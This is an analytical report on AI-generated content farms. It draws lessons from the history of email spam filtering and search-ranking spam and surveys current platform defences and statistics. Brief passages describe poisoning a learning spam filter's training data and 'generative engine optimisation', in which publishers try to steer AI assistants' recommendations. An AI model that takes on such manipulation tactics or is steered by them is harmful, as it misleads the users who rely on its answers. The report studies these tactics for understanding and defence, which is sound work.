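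Whitt also wondered whether slop had been holding down advertising prices by adding so many ad slots. If so, removing slop could raise the income of the remaining creators. The platform would gain only if prices rose enough to make up for the lost slots. If it lost 10% of its slots, it would need to charge 11% more for the rest to earn the same amount.

Slop aimed at children draws stronger objections. More than 200 organisations signed a letter about it in April 2026, according to Fortune's *AI 'slop' is flooding YouTube Kids* (2026). A platform may take the campaign seriously even if the videos bring in little money, because parents who lose trust in the platform can move their children to another service.

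### The EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) makes both kinds of mistake more expensive for a platform. A platform that removes a post, suspends an account or stops a creator's payments must give the user a reason and offer a free way to complain. Users can then take the dispute to a body such as Appeals Centre Europe. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to children or to public debate, and the Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for breaking the law.

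The DSA doesn't require platforms to remove dull or repetitive videos. In the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions enforced the platforms' own terms rather than removing content that someone had reported as illegal, according to the European Commission. A platform can therefore choose how much slop to allow, but a vague rule against it will be harder to explain to thousands of creators who complain.

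An AI-generated news report about a war is more likely to pose a systemic risk than a cat melodrama is. In March 2026, a media charity challenged TikTok's decision to leave up a video in which someone had used AI to fake a newsreader's words about Russian missiles. Appeals Centre Europe found that the video broke TikTok's policy on AI-generated content. The video was still online in mid-April because the centre's decisions are not binding.

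The law also requires platforms to publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, according to the European Commission. The first reports in a common format were due in February 2026, and the largest platforms must publish them twice a year (European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026)). A common format makes platforms easier to compare, but their error rates aren't comparable if one measures errors by appeals and another by random samples. This matters because automated systems make most detections. In the first half of 2025, they accounted for 99% of the YouTube actions in the EU for which Google recorded a detection method.

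Researchers could provide a better check by estimating the error rate from a random sample of terminated channels rather than from appeals. The DSA lets approved researchers request unpublished data from the largest platforms if they need it to study systemic risks in the EU. A platform can ask the authorities to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security. It would have reason to do so for the signals that link a farm's accounts, since an operator who learned them would know what to hide.

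## What happened in the contest over email spam?

Email providers have filtered mass-produced content for far longer than video platforms have. Spam is unsolicited bulk email, usually sent to sell something, steal from recipients or infect their computers. Spammers still send it in enormous quantities, but most people now see little of it.

### Filters that read the text

Early filters blocked known spam servers and looked for suspicious phrases. SpamAssassin, one of the most ambitious, scored each email against hundreds of hand-written rules. Spammers beat such rules within days by misspelling words and inventing new ones, according to a history of spam filtering on the news site 150sec.

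In August 2002, the programmer Paul Graham proposed a filter that learned from each user's own email by counting how often every word appeared in spam and in legitimate messages. In a simple version, the odds that a message is spam are

$$\text{prior odds}\times\prod_i\frac{P(\text{word}_i\mid\text{spam})}{P(\text{word}_i\mid\text{legitimate})}.$$

Graham trained a filter on about 4,000 spam emails and about 4,000 legitimate ones. Fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam emails got past it, and it blocked no legitimate ones. Within two years, other filters were reported to be more than 99% accurate.

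The formula treats each word as separate evidence, so spammers could outweigh the suspicious words with ordinary ones. Suppose spam and legitimate email are equally common, and an advertisement for diet pills contains three words that are each ten times as common in spam. The odds are 1,000 to 1 that it is spam. If the spammer adds ten words that are each twice as common in legitimate email, the odds fall by a factor of 1,024, to about even. Spammers often hid the extra words from the reader.

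They also disguised the suspicious words. "Mortgage" became "M0rtgag3", or contained a Cyrillic letter that looked the same on screen but made the word unfamiliar to the filter. When filters learned these spellings, spammers split words with invisible formatting. 150sec reports that each trick often met a countermeasure within days. (A later section covers a game-theoretic model of this exchange.)

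Some spammers then removed the text. The cybersecurity company Kaspersky identified graphics as the distinguishing feature of spam in 2006. *The game goes on* (2006), a conference talk, described spammers who put a whole message into an attached image and randomised the image. A filter that counted words had no text to analyse, and one that matched known files would find no match because each file was new.

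At first, spammers had little idea which tricks worked, because they couldn't tell when a filter had caught an email. In 2004, the creator of the POPFile filter found that evasion without feedback succeeded only 0.04% of the time. Spammers got feedback by using tracking pixels, invisible images that an email program fetched from the spammer's server when someone opened the message. They could then send thousands of variants and see which ones arrived. With feedback, an email needed fewer than 30 added words to get through, instead of hundreds. Email programs responded by not loading remote images automatically. Platforms can't cut off a content farm's feedback as easily, because honest creators also rely on view counts.

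Spammers can corrupt a filter that learns from new messages. If they fill spam with words such as "meeting" and "invoice", and users mark it as spam, the filter becomes more likely to block real emails that contain those words. Barreno (2008), in *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, tested this on SpamBayes, an open-source filter based on Graham's idea. An attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the filter unusable. A more targeted version stopped victims from receiving particular emails 90% of the time. These experiments show that the attack was possible, but not that spammers used it widely.

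### Blocking the sender

Providers also began to judge messages by who sent them. A blocklist records internet addresses that have sent spam, and a reputation system scores each address on its past behaviour. Rewording an email doesn't help a spammer whose address has a bad record.

Spammers needed addresses that were not yet on blocklists. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) explains that this pushed them towards large botnets, networks of infected computers that send spam without their owners' knowledge. Text filters pushed spammers to make each email slightly different and to send more of them.

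### What 350 million spam emails earned

Kanich and colleagues infiltrated Storm, one of these botnets, to measure how many sales spam produces. Storm's operators sent instructions to the infected computers through intermediate machines. The researchers infected eight of their own machines, which Storm used as intermediaries, and changed the links in the instructions that passed through them. Spam recipients who clicked these links reached the researchers' copy of the spammers' online pharmacy. The copy returned an error at checkout, and the researchers counted each attempt to pay as a sale.

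The pharmacy campaign ran for 26 days in March and April 2008:

| Stage | Number | Share of emails |
|---|---:|---:|
| Emails the botnet tried to send | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the pharmacy | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 0.000008% |

Kanich and colleagues found that the botnet they studied made one sale for every 12.4 million emails. They also added their own test accounts to the mailing lists to measure how many emails got past spam filters. About one email in 15,000 reached the inbox at Gmail and one in 58,000 at Yahoo, while none did at Hotmail. A commercial filter at their university let through one in 760. They caution against ranking the providers by these figures, which come from a single campaign.

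If every provider had filtered as well as Gmail, only about 24,000 of the emails would have reached an inbox, and 44% of their recipients would have had to click to produce 10,522 visits. Most visitors therefore probably used providers with weaker filters, although some may have opened the emails in their spam folders. The researchers found many small mail domains that seemed to have no effective defence.

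Infected computers were usually blocklisted quickly. Of those that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared on a major blocklist at some point, most of them before the researchers saw them receive any orders to send spam. The rest of that 81% were typically listed within an hour and a half of receiving orders. But Storm could replace the listed computers. It sent fake electronic postcards that installed its software, and the researchers estimated that these could infect 3,500 to 8,500 new computers a day.

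The 28 sales would have brought in $2,731.88. At the reported market price of just under $80 per million emails, sending the spam would have cost more than $25,000. The pharmacy would probably have kept about half of the revenue, so a spammer who hired someone else's botnet could have afforded only about $4 per million. Kanich and colleagues suspect that Storm's operators ran the campaign themselves and paid no such fee.

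The researchers had intercepted about 1.5% of the botnet, which suggests that the whole campaign could have earned around $3.5 million a year. That estimate is very uncertain, since they could easily have seen 20 sales or 40 by chance. Kanich and colleagues still suggested that, because the profit margin was thin, new defences could make spam unprofitable even if they did not stop every message.

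### Four months without McColo

On 11 November 2008, two internet companies cut off McColo, a hosting firm in California, after *The Washington Post* showed them what McColo's customers were doing. Servers at McColo controlled six major botnets. Spamhaus, an anti-spam organisation, then recorded about 60% fewer attempts to deliver spam. When McColo briefly regained a connection through another company, the bots started sending spam again, which is strong evidence that the shutdown caused the drop.

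Other organisations reported falls in spam of between 5% and 90%. Spamhaus thought the low figures probably came from companies that counted spam only after blocklists had removed most of it. In *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, Clayton (2009) found a similar effect at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Before the shutdown, the provider rejected up to 900,000 emails a day because they were sent to addresses that did not exist, and afterwards it rejected about 50,000. The number of emails caught by its blocklists also fell by a larger proportion than spam as a whole, so much of the spam that disappeared was the easiest kind to block.

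Recipients may have noticed little difference. One mail administrator, Bergman (2008), reported in *McColo and SPAM* that incoming email had dropped from more than 200,000 messages a day to 50,000, but the system accepted about 1,000 a day both before and after the shutdown.

Spam returned to its earlier volume about four months after McColo went offline. In early 2009, Google's email security service reported that spam had risen by 156% since the shutdown but was still below its earlier level (Converge Digest). By the second half of March, it had fully recovered (Hines, 2009, *Google: Spam Keeps on Trucking*).

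The spammers also became harder to shut down. InternetNews' *Report Says Spam Arms Race Escalating* described a new generation of botnets designed to avoid another shutdown like McColo's. Mega-D, one of the botnets competing to fill the gap McColo left, reached 40% of all spam by sending more from each of a smaller number of computers. Internet providers could identify and block those computers' addresses more easily, so Mega-D could not sustain that volume for long.

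### Three banks behind 95% of the goods

Spammers could replace computers and servers, but they also needed a way to collect money. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the part of the business that would be hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion links from spam between August and October 2010 and followed them to shops selling medicines, counterfeit luxury goods and pirated software. They found just 45 sales programmes behind about 69,000 web domains. These programmes typically paid spammers a commission of 30–50%.

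The researchers then tried to buy from these shops 120 times, using a different prepaid Visa card for each purchase. Card companies authorised 76 of the payments, and the records showed that these had gone to only 13 banks.

| What the seller needed | Largest suppliers | Replacing a supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Web domain | One registrar had almost 40% of the domains | Under $1 per domain in bulk |
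| Web hosting | One company hosted over 10% of the web servers | Available on demand, from about $30 a month |
| Card payments | Three banks handled over 95% of the goods | Days or weeks, with set-up fees and money held back |

The 95% figure is weighted by how much spam advertised each programme. The researchers could not buy from every shop, so they assumed that all of a programme's shops used the same bank. They found only two exceptions in their purchases.

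If a registrar had cancelled 40% of the domains, it would have caused more immediate disruption than most other interventions, but the sellers could have bought new domains cheaply the same day. Finding another bank was much harder, since few would knowingly accept such high-risk business. In the four months after the study, some programmes kept their banks and many changed. The researchers named nine that changed. Six of these moved to another of the 13 banks, and the other three, all among the largest pharmacy programmes, moved to the only new bank that appeared.

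Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American banks refuse card payments to the banks on such a list. Investigators could update the list with a few test purchases, faster than a seller could open a new account. The study did not test this. One person in the trade later complained that, because of Visa, some programmes were lucky to get half their payments through in certain countries. This is only an anecdote, but it describes the kind of damage the researchers had predicted.

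### Proving who sent a message

Email's original design let anyone put any address in the "From" line, so a spammer could pose as a bank. Three standards, introduced from the mid-2000s onwards, make this harder. With the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), the owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers that may send its email. DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) adds a digital signature that the recipient's provider can check. Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance (DMARC) requires at least one of these checks to match the domain in the "From" line, and lets the owner ask providers to reject messages that fail.

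Authentication does not show that a message is wanted. A spammer can buy a domain and sign every email correctly. But the domain builds up its own reputation, and the spammer has to replace it when that reputation gets too poor.

In February 2024, Google and Yahoo began to require all three standards from bulk senders. Google applies its rules to anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. Marketing emails must also let people unsubscribe with one click, and senders must keep the share of their emails that users report as spam below 0.3%. For someone who sends 5,000 messages a day, 15 complaints a day would be too many. Users can still report an unwanted email no matter how often spammers rewrite it.

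A spammer could avoid the bulk rules by sending fewer than 5,000 emails a day from each domain. Sending a million a day would take just over 200 domains. If each domain cost $1 and lasted only a day before providers blocked it, the domains would add about $200 to the cost of sending a million emails, which is 50 times what the Storm campaign could have afforded. If each lasted a year, they would add less than $1 per million. The value of authentication therefore depends on how quickly providers recognise a bad domain.

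### Spam in 2025 and 2026

Spam made up 44.99% of global email traffic in 2025, according to Kaspersky (2026). The company had put the 2006 share on the Russian internet at 70–80%. The two figures cover different populations, and spam's share can fall without a drop in the amount of spam if legitimate email grows.

Far less spam reaches people. Google said in 2023 that Gmail stops more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. The figure is Google's own, and any classifier's misses are hard to count. If a provider received the mix of email Kaspersky reported and blocked 99.9% of the spam, its users would see about one spam message for every 1,200 legitimate ones.

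Spammers have adopted generative AI quickly. The security company Barracuda, working with Columbia University and the University of Chicago, studied unsolicited and malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025 (*Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI*, 2025). To train detectors, the researchers assumed that emails from before ChatGPT's release were human-written. They estimated that by April 2025 AI was writing at least 51% of spam, but only about 14% of business email compromise attacks, in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier to obtain money.

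Those percentages describe emails that someone had already recognised as spam or an attack, so they can't show whether AI helps spam get past filters. The study's lead author told Columbia Engineering that attackers mainly used AI to remove typos and grammatical errors rather than to change their strategies, though this could make spam harder to detect and more convincing. The study also found signs that spammers used AI to produce several versions of the same message, as Storm had done with templates in 2008. Asaf Cidon, another of the researchers, was not worried about AI-written spam as long as it remained text (Shein (2025), in *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*).

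### Why spam stayed common but became less visible

Better filters give spammers a reason to send more. If a filter lets through one email in 1,000, a spammer has to send a billion to reach a million inboxes. At $80 per million emails sent, the cost rises from $80 to $80,000. The spammer may still profit if sending is cheap enough, so the volume of spam can stay high even though each person sees less of it.

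A text filter raises a spammer's costs only while it recognises the text. Fixed rules failed within days because spammers could easily change their spelling. Filters that learn have remained useful for more than twenty years, but only because providers keep retraining them. Blocklists forced spammers to keep infecting new computers, and pressure on banks threatened banking arrangements that could take weeks to replace.

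The history suggests that a defence lasts longer when spammers have to replace something scarce to get around it. McColo is a partial exception, since botnet operators recovered from the loss of this major host in four months. Each defence's contribution is also hard to estimate, because providers used many defences at once and nobody ran an experiment in which some providers had authentication but no text filters.

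### How content farms differ from spammers

An email provider has little reason to tolerate spam, because receiving and storing the messages costs money and the provider may lose users if it delivers them. A video platform, by contrast, can earn advertising income from a content farm's videos.

Recipients also agree much more about spam than viewers do about slop. Hardly anyone wants an unsolicited advertisement for counterfeit pills, so a "report spam" button gives the provider fairly reliable labels. But millions of people chose to watch the cat melodrama. If some of them enjoyed it and others reported it, the platform would have to decide whose judgement to follow.

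Platforms can cut off some content farms' income more easily than email providers could cut off spammers' income. Spammers collected their money through banks that email providers did not control, and researchers had to make test purchases to identify them. YouTube pays its creators directly and can stop at any time, though this does not affect farms that earn their money elsewhere.

The largest difference between email spam and content farms is that platforms recommend content to their users. A spammer who wants ten times as many readers has to send roughly ten times as many emails, because no email provider forwards the most engaging spam to millions of other users. A farm can reach a huge audience with one video if the platform recommends it. If a platform removed 999 of a farm's 1,000 videos and the last one drew 100 million views, it would have blocked 99.9% of the farm's videos, but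 users would still have viewed the farm's content 100 million times.

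## What happened in the contest over search rankings?

Search spam resembles content farming more than email spam does, because search spammers are trying to climb a ranking. A web page at the top of Google's results can reach everyone who types that query, so publishers spend heavily on search engine optimisation (SEO), the work of making pages rank higher. Fortune (2024) called SEO a $76 billion business in 2023. Much of this work is harmless, such as giving a page a clear title. It becomes spam when a publisher raises a page's rank without making the page more useful.

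Google, like YouTube, has mixed interests. It wants useful search results, but its AdSense service sells advertisements on other people's websites and shares the income with their owners. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) found AdSense on 17% of the websites it classified as mostly AI-written and on 12% of the others. Google therefore earns money from some sites that its search engine may have reason to demote.

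### Counting words, then links

Early search engines ranked pages largely by how often they contained the words in the query. Publishers responded with keyword stuffing. A page might repeat "cheap flights" hundreds of times in white letters on a white background, which the search engine counted but readers never saw. Search engines can limit the reward for repetition. Under a common setting of BM25, a standard formula for matching pages to queries, ten mentions of a word earn about twice as many points as one, and a hundred mentions earn only 11% more than ten.

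Google also counted links. Its PageRank formula treats a link as a vote, and gives more weight to votes from important pages:

$$PR(p)=\frac{0.15}{N}+0.85\sum_{q\to p}\frac{PR(q)}{L(q)},$$

where N is the number of pages on the web, the sum covers every page q that links to p, and L(q) is the number of links on q. The score is the share of time that an imaginary surfer would spend on the page, if the surfer usually followed a random link but jumped to a random page 15% of the time.

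The first term gives every page a small score, even if nobody links to it. Spammers exploited this with link farms, large groups of pages that exist only to link to something else. A farm of 1,000 pages that each link only to the same target gives that target about 128 times the average page's score.

In 2004, researchers at Stanford University and Yahoo proposed a countermeasure called TrustRank. They examined 1,250 candidate sites by hand and chose 178 trusted ones. In TrustRank, the surfer jumps only to those sites instead of to random pages. The surfer would never reach the 1,000 pages in the example, so those pages would have no score to pass on. To beat this system, a spammer needs a link from somewhere the surfer does go. The spammer might buy a link, post one in a blog's comments, or take over an abandoned domain that still has its old links, but all of these are harder to multiply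 than pages.

### Panda and the content farms of 2010

By about 2010, some companies were climbing the rankings with original articles rather than fake links. Demand Media, which owned the how-to site eHow, used software to choose titles based on popular searches and advertising prices. It paid freelancers about $15 an article, and in 2009 it was publishing around 4,000 articles and videos a day. The articles were on topic, so Google had little reason to demote them based on word or link counts.

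Google tried to measure quality more directly with Panda, an update it released in February 2011. It had asked people questions about websites, such as whether they would trust the site with their credit card details. It then built a classifier that separated the sites they trusted from the ones they didn't. Panda judged whole sites, so weak articles could lower the rankings of good ones on the same site. Google said the update noticeably changed the results of 11.8% of searches in the United States.

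The first version demoted several of eHow's rivals but not eHow, which dropped in the rankings after a second version in April. Demand Media deleted weak articles, but by the end of the year it had lost more than half its stock market value, which suggests that a ranking update could seriously damage a content farm.

HubPages, a site with many independent authors, instead gave each author a separate subdomain so that Google would judge them separately, and some of them recovered their traffic. This changed what Google counted as a site without improving any of the articles. Content farms on video platforms can similarly divide their videos among many channels.

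### Penguin and the trouble with punishing links

In April 2012, Google released Penguin, an update that targeted keyword stuffing and artificial links and affected about 3.1% of searches in English. Google did not publish the signals it used, but a site with hundreds of links that all read "cheap flights" would have been an obvious target.

Demoting sites for bad links creates a new kind of attack. Website owners can't control who links to them, so a business could buy spam links that pointed to a competitor. In October 2012, Google gave owners a tool to disown unwanted links. But an owner who had cleaned up a site's links still had to wait for Google to run Penguin again, and one wait lasted almost two years, from October 2014 to September 2016.

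Google then made Penguin run continuously and ignore spam links rather than demote the sites they pointed to. Competitors could no longer do a site much harm by pointing such links at it, and Google's mistakes did less damage to honest sites. But a spammer who gets caught now loses only the money spent on the links. A video platform faces a similar choice when it decides whether to terminate a suspected farm or just stop recommending it.

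### A year of product reviews

Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is Google Getting Worse?*, tested how long the effects of such updates last. They wrote 7,392 queries of the form "best headphones" or "best anvils" and saved the top 20 results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, a privacy service they used to get Google's results. They first did this in August 2022, then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. For comparison, they ran the queries on ChatNoir, a simple research engine that uses BM25 to search a fixed collection of popular pages.

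The researchers looked especially at affiliate links, which pay a website a commission when a reader buys the linked product. The site earns the same commission whether or not anyone there has tested the product.

| | Google | Bing | DuckDuckGo | ChatNoir |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Results with affiliate links | 29% | 42% | 41% | 18% |
| Spam sites among the most frequent sites | 9% | 23% | 31% | 3% |

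On average, pages nearer the top had more affiliate links and more repetitive wording. This doesn't show that affiliate links help a page rank, because publishers who expect to earn commissions have more reason to pay for SEO. Bevendorff and colleagues also caution that their averages cannot predict where an individual page will appear.

Spam sites usually disappeared quickly, especially after Google updated its ranking. Two updates in August and September 2022 had the largest effect. But between updates, pages with affiliate links slowly regained their positions. Bevendorff and colleagues concluded that neither side was winning, and that spam kept leaving the results and coming back.

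Sites that mixed low-effort reviews with real editorial content lasted longer than pure spam. Magazines were the most common newcomers among the 30 sites that appeared most often, which suggests that a trusted publication could make money by adding a section of low-effort reviews. Such sites are hard to classify. When two of the researchers sorted the sites by hand, they disagreed seven times about whether a site was a magazine or a review farm, and five times about whether one was a review farm or spam.

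News outlets presented the study as proof that Google was getting worse. The search journalist Barry Schwartz objected on Search Engine Roundtable that the paper had found Google improving. Google made the same point, and added that the study covered only product reviews and had found Google ahead of its competitors. These objections are fair when applied to affiliate spam. But the wording of the results grew more repetitive in all the commercial search engines over the year, so Google may have removed the worst spam without giving users better reviews.

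### The policy on "scaled content abuse"

The study ended when AI-written pages were much rarer than they are now. In March 2024, Google replaced its rule against automatically generated spam with one against "scaled content abuse". According to Rijo's *Explaining Scaled Content Abuse* (2026), the new rule covers producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, whether AI, people or both write them. Google therefore no longer had to establish who wrote a page, and a farm couldn't escape the rule by hiring people to edit AI text. The rule didn't ban the use of AI in itself, and a Google spokesperson said in Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) that not all content made with AI is spam.

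Google announced two other rules at the same time. One banned publishers from taking over an expired domain to exploit its reputation. The other dealt with trusted sites that hosted outside companies' pages to help those pages rank higher, much like some of the magazines' review sections. In April 2024, Google said that its changes had reduced low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 45%. It didn't publish how it calculated this figure, so outsiders could not check it or see whether the reduction lasted.

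Google has since released spam updates more often. Rijo (2026), in *Google's spam update ends after nearly 14 days; violating sites risk demotion*, gives the dates of four in 2026:

| Started | Days since the last one started | Time to complete |
|---|---:|---:|
| 24 March | – | 19.5 hours |
| 24 June | 92 | About 2 days |
| 18 August | 55 | About 3 days |
| 24 September | 37 | 13 days, 16 hours |

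The shorter gaps could mean that Google now recognises new spam faster, or that there is more spam to deal with. Google did not say which sites the September update targeted or how many searches it affected. In *Google September 2026 Spam Update Is Rolling Out*, Schwartz (2026) warned that any update can cause collateral damage.

Despite the reports that linked SAFE to the September update, no public evidence shows that Google uses either SAFE or S-CTS in Search.

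### How much of the web is AI-written?

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that 24% of web pages contained text that AI had written or edited by August 2026. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and corrected for their AI detectors' mistakes. The Pew Research Center detected signs of AI authorship on only 10% of the pages it sampled, but on 35% of those with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, according to Southern (2026), in *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports*. Pew sampled only English pages and did not correct for its detector's mistakes.

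The share is higher among new articles. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite, reports that about half of new English-language articles were mainly AI-written in early 2026, a share that had barely changed since early 2025. Visokay and colleagues, however, found AI text spreading faster than before. Both findings can be right because Graphite counted only new articles. If half of each year's new pages are AI-written, the AI-written share of the whole web will keep rising as long as older pages contain less AI text.

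### How much of it ranks?

Far fewer AI-written articles appear in Google's results. Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* examined the first two pages of results for 31,493 queries, collected in June 2025. It classified 14% of the articles as mainly AI-written, but only 7% of those in first place. Graphite's 2024 study, *AI Content & Search*, used a different detector and classified 12% of all results as AI-written.

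Graphite estimated that its 2025 detector wrongly flagged 4.2% of human-written articles. Correcting for the detector's errors lowers the 14% figure to about 10%, and the 7% figure for first place to about 3%.

Half of new articles are AI-written, compared with 10% of those that rank in Google. This gap overstates how well Google filters AI writing, because many articles that rank well are older than ChatGPT. For a fairer comparison, Graphite paired AI-written and human-written pages that ranked for the same query, and the human-written page tended to rank higher.

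Google could produce this result without detecting AI, because a search engine that favours well-linked sites will show fewer AI-written pages. Visokay and colleagues divided websites into six tiers by PageRank. In the most linked-to tier, which includes sites such as the Internet Archive, 12% of pages contained AI text. In the least linked-to tier, which is full of small-business and personal sites, 27% did.

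Bing ranked AI-written sites only slightly lower than others. The researchers He and Govindan searched it for 10,000 titles from wikiHow, a how-to site, between February and August 2025. Of the 18,169 websites they could classify in the top 20 results, 13.6% were mostly AI-written. These sites had an average position of 11.7, compared with 11.2 for the rest. At least one appeared in the top ten for 44% of queries. These results don't prove that Google filters better, because Graphite used different queries and a different detector, and counted articles rather than websites.

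The true share in Bing's results was probably higher than 13.6%. He and Govindan judged each site by 15 of its pages and missed only about 2% of the test sites they had built in 2025 with an AI tool from Wix, a web design company. After Wix overhauled the tool in September 2026, they built another 67 sites and detected none of them. Pangram, a commercial detector, recognised all the new sites, but checking 100,000 websites with it would cost more than $100,000, compared with about $300 for their own method.

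### Link farms and old domains return

Some operators of AI-written sites use the much older trick of publishing on existing web addresses, which can have links and a reputation that a new site would take years to earn. About two thirds of the AI-written sites that He and Govindan found through Bing were on addresses that existed before 2023. A third of these older addresses had apparently been unused or inactive before AI text appeared on them. One had belonged to a non-profit called the Center for Governmental Studies and now hosted generic articles on subjects from the weather to tattoos.

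He and Govindan also found 32 nearly identical sites that carried no advertisements. All of them linked to customers of SAPE, a Russian network that sells links to websites that want to rank higher. The sites worked as a link farm, but each page now had plausible text around its links.

Another group looked more like the content farms of 2010. Its 18 sites had together published over 290,000 posts on narrow subjects such as eggs, and each site credited all its posts to one invented author. At Demand Media's $15 an article, the posts would have cost about $4.4 million. The researchers linked the sites through their shared AdSense account. The operator could vary the text endlessly but still needed an account to receive the money, just as the spammers had needed banks.

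### Pages written for AI assistants

Publishers are also trying to influence what AI assistants recommend, a practice known as generative engine optimisation (GEO). For example, a company might publish a list of the ten best accounting programs and put its own first, hoping an assistant will repeat the recommendation. If one does, the company can gain customers even if nobody visits the page.

Google seems to have made this tactic less effective. The search consultant Lily Ray found that AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in Google's search results, had become 38% less likely to cite lists in which a brand ranks itself first. When they did cite such a list, they left out the brand 83% of the time, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*. But publishers can change the format. The Chinese network described earlier replaced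 many of its rankings with articles that claimed to correct misleading rankings.

AI-written articles may get into assistants' answers slightly more easily than into Google's ordinary results. In Graphite's 2025 study, 18% of the articles that ChatGPT and Perplexity cited were mainly AI-written, compared with 14% in Google's results. The difference is small, and Graphite used far fewer queries for the assistants than for Google.

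If AI assistants come to rely on AI-written pages, they could spread one another's recommendations. In a Graphite simulation described in Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* (2026), models that drew on AI-written references became increasingly likely to recommend the same things. Anyone who got a product into the early answers could benefit for a long time, though a simulation can't show how often this happens in practice.

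### What 834 million ad requests measure

Many AI-written sites still depend on human visitors and advertising. Monthly ad requests to AI slop pages rose from 184 million in January 2026 to 834 million in September, according to *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026). The numbers come from DoubleVerify, which measures online advertising and helps advertisers avoid such pages. The article does not explain how DoubleVerify decides that a page is slop, or whether it monitored the same amount of advertising throughout. Some of the increase could therefore come from better detection or wider monitoring.

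One visitor can also generate many ad requests, because a page sends one each time it needs to fill an advertising space, and a farm can design its pages to do this often. Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026) describes a network that DoubleVerify investigated after the operators left their AI prompts visible in the sites' code. Some of its pages had dozens of slides, each with several advertisements that changed every few seconds, according to Mediaweek. If a page has 30 slides and each slide makes ten requests, a reader who views them all generates 300. At that rate, 834 million requests would take fewer than 2.8 million complete visits. DoubleVerify estimated that an article on the network could cost less than $2.25 to generate.

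AI slop still receives a small part of advertisers' money, 1.3–2.4% of the automated spending measured on the open web in an analysis published by the Trustworthy Accountability Group (2026), an advertising industry body. Slop sites scored slightly better than other sites on the usual measures of quality. People had a chance to see 77.2% of their advertisements, compared with 74.9% elsewhere, and fewer of their visits appeared to be fake. Those measures check whether a real person could see the advertisement, not whether the page is worth reading, so advertisers who rely on them to buy space will keep paying slop sites.

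### What search history predicts for video platforms

If content farms follow the same course as search spam, slop will often drop sharply after a platform's update and then partly recover. Measurements from the first few weeks would therefore make each update look more effective than it is. Farms that survive should also start to look more like ordinary publishers, perhaps by adding human presenters or mixing cheaply made videos with careful ones. The platform would then have less blatant slop but more borderline cases, where reviewers disagree and mistakes are more likely.

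Small, honest publishers would probably bear many of those mistakes. Links and reputation help against spam because they take time to earn, but a new site lacks them for the same reason. About 73% of the pages in Visokay and colleagues' least linked-to tier contained no AI text, so a search engine that distrusted the whole tier would demote far more human-written pages than AI-written ones. HouseFresh, a small site that tests air purifiers, said in 2024 that it had lost 91% of its visits from Google while large magazines ranked above it. That is the site's own account, and a lower rank isn't always a mistake, but ranking by links and reputation would cause this kind of harm. New video channels could suffer similarly if a platform relied more on a channel's age and past audience.

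It is less clear whether generative AI changes the balance. Panda damaged Demand Media partly because the company had already paid for its articles. A farm that produces articles for almost nothing can lose most of them and start again, so demotion may discourage it less. However, Graphite suspects that the AI-written share of new articles stopped growing because publishers found that these articles ranked poorly. If so, poor rankings can discourage production even when articles cost almost nothing to produce. But the share would also have levelled off if most of the publishers who wanted to use AI had already started by 2025.

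## Are platform defences holding now?

Reports about AI slop often mix up how much farms upload (supply), how much of it people see or hear (exposure), how much money it earns (income) and how much of it platforms remove. Suppose a farm uploads 99 videos that get 100 views each, and a human creator uploads one that gets a million. The farm then accounts for 99% of the uploads but about 1% of the views. It may earn nothing if its channels don't qualify for payment.

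### Why removals can rise

Removal counts are the easiest figures to find because platforms publish them, but they are hard to interpret without knowing how many videos farms uploaded. Suppose a platform removed 1,000 of the 2,000 videos that farms uploaded last year, and removed 1,600 this year. If farms uploaded 2,000 again, the platform caught 80% of them, and the number it missed fell from 1,000 to 400. If farms uploaded 3,200, the platform still caught only half, and the number it missed rose to 1,600.

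Falling totals are just as ambiguous. YouTube terminated 20.5 million channels in one quarter of 2023 but about 12 million in all of 2025. Spammers may have opened fewer channels, or YouTube may have caught a smaller share of them. The Next Web's *AI slop has found politics* gives a much lower total of 1.6 million accounts removed for spam in a year. Since YouTube terminated most of the 12 million for spam and similar deception, the two totals probably count different things. If S-CTS does run on YouTube, its reported 130,000 terminations in six months would be about 2% of all YouTube terminations over six months at the 2025 rate.

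Removal counts can also change when a platform changes its procedures. *YouTube is testing new fixes for spam violations* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that YouTube is testing a system that lets channels edit or delete videos that may break its rules. If YouTube adopts it, removals could fall even if farms upload as much as before.

### Kapwing's list of slop channels

The most widely quoted figures on YouTube slop come from Kapwing, which sells video-editing tools. For its *AI Slop Report*, Kapwing's staff checked the top 100 trending channels in every country by hand in October 2025. They found 278 AI slop channels among 15,000, with a combined 63 billion views, according to the Daily Dot.

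That is 1.9% of the channels. Kapwing defined slop as careless, low-quality content made to farm views or sway opinion, so its staff had to judge quality and motive from the outside. A list of trending channels also leaves out farms that spread their videos over many small channels.

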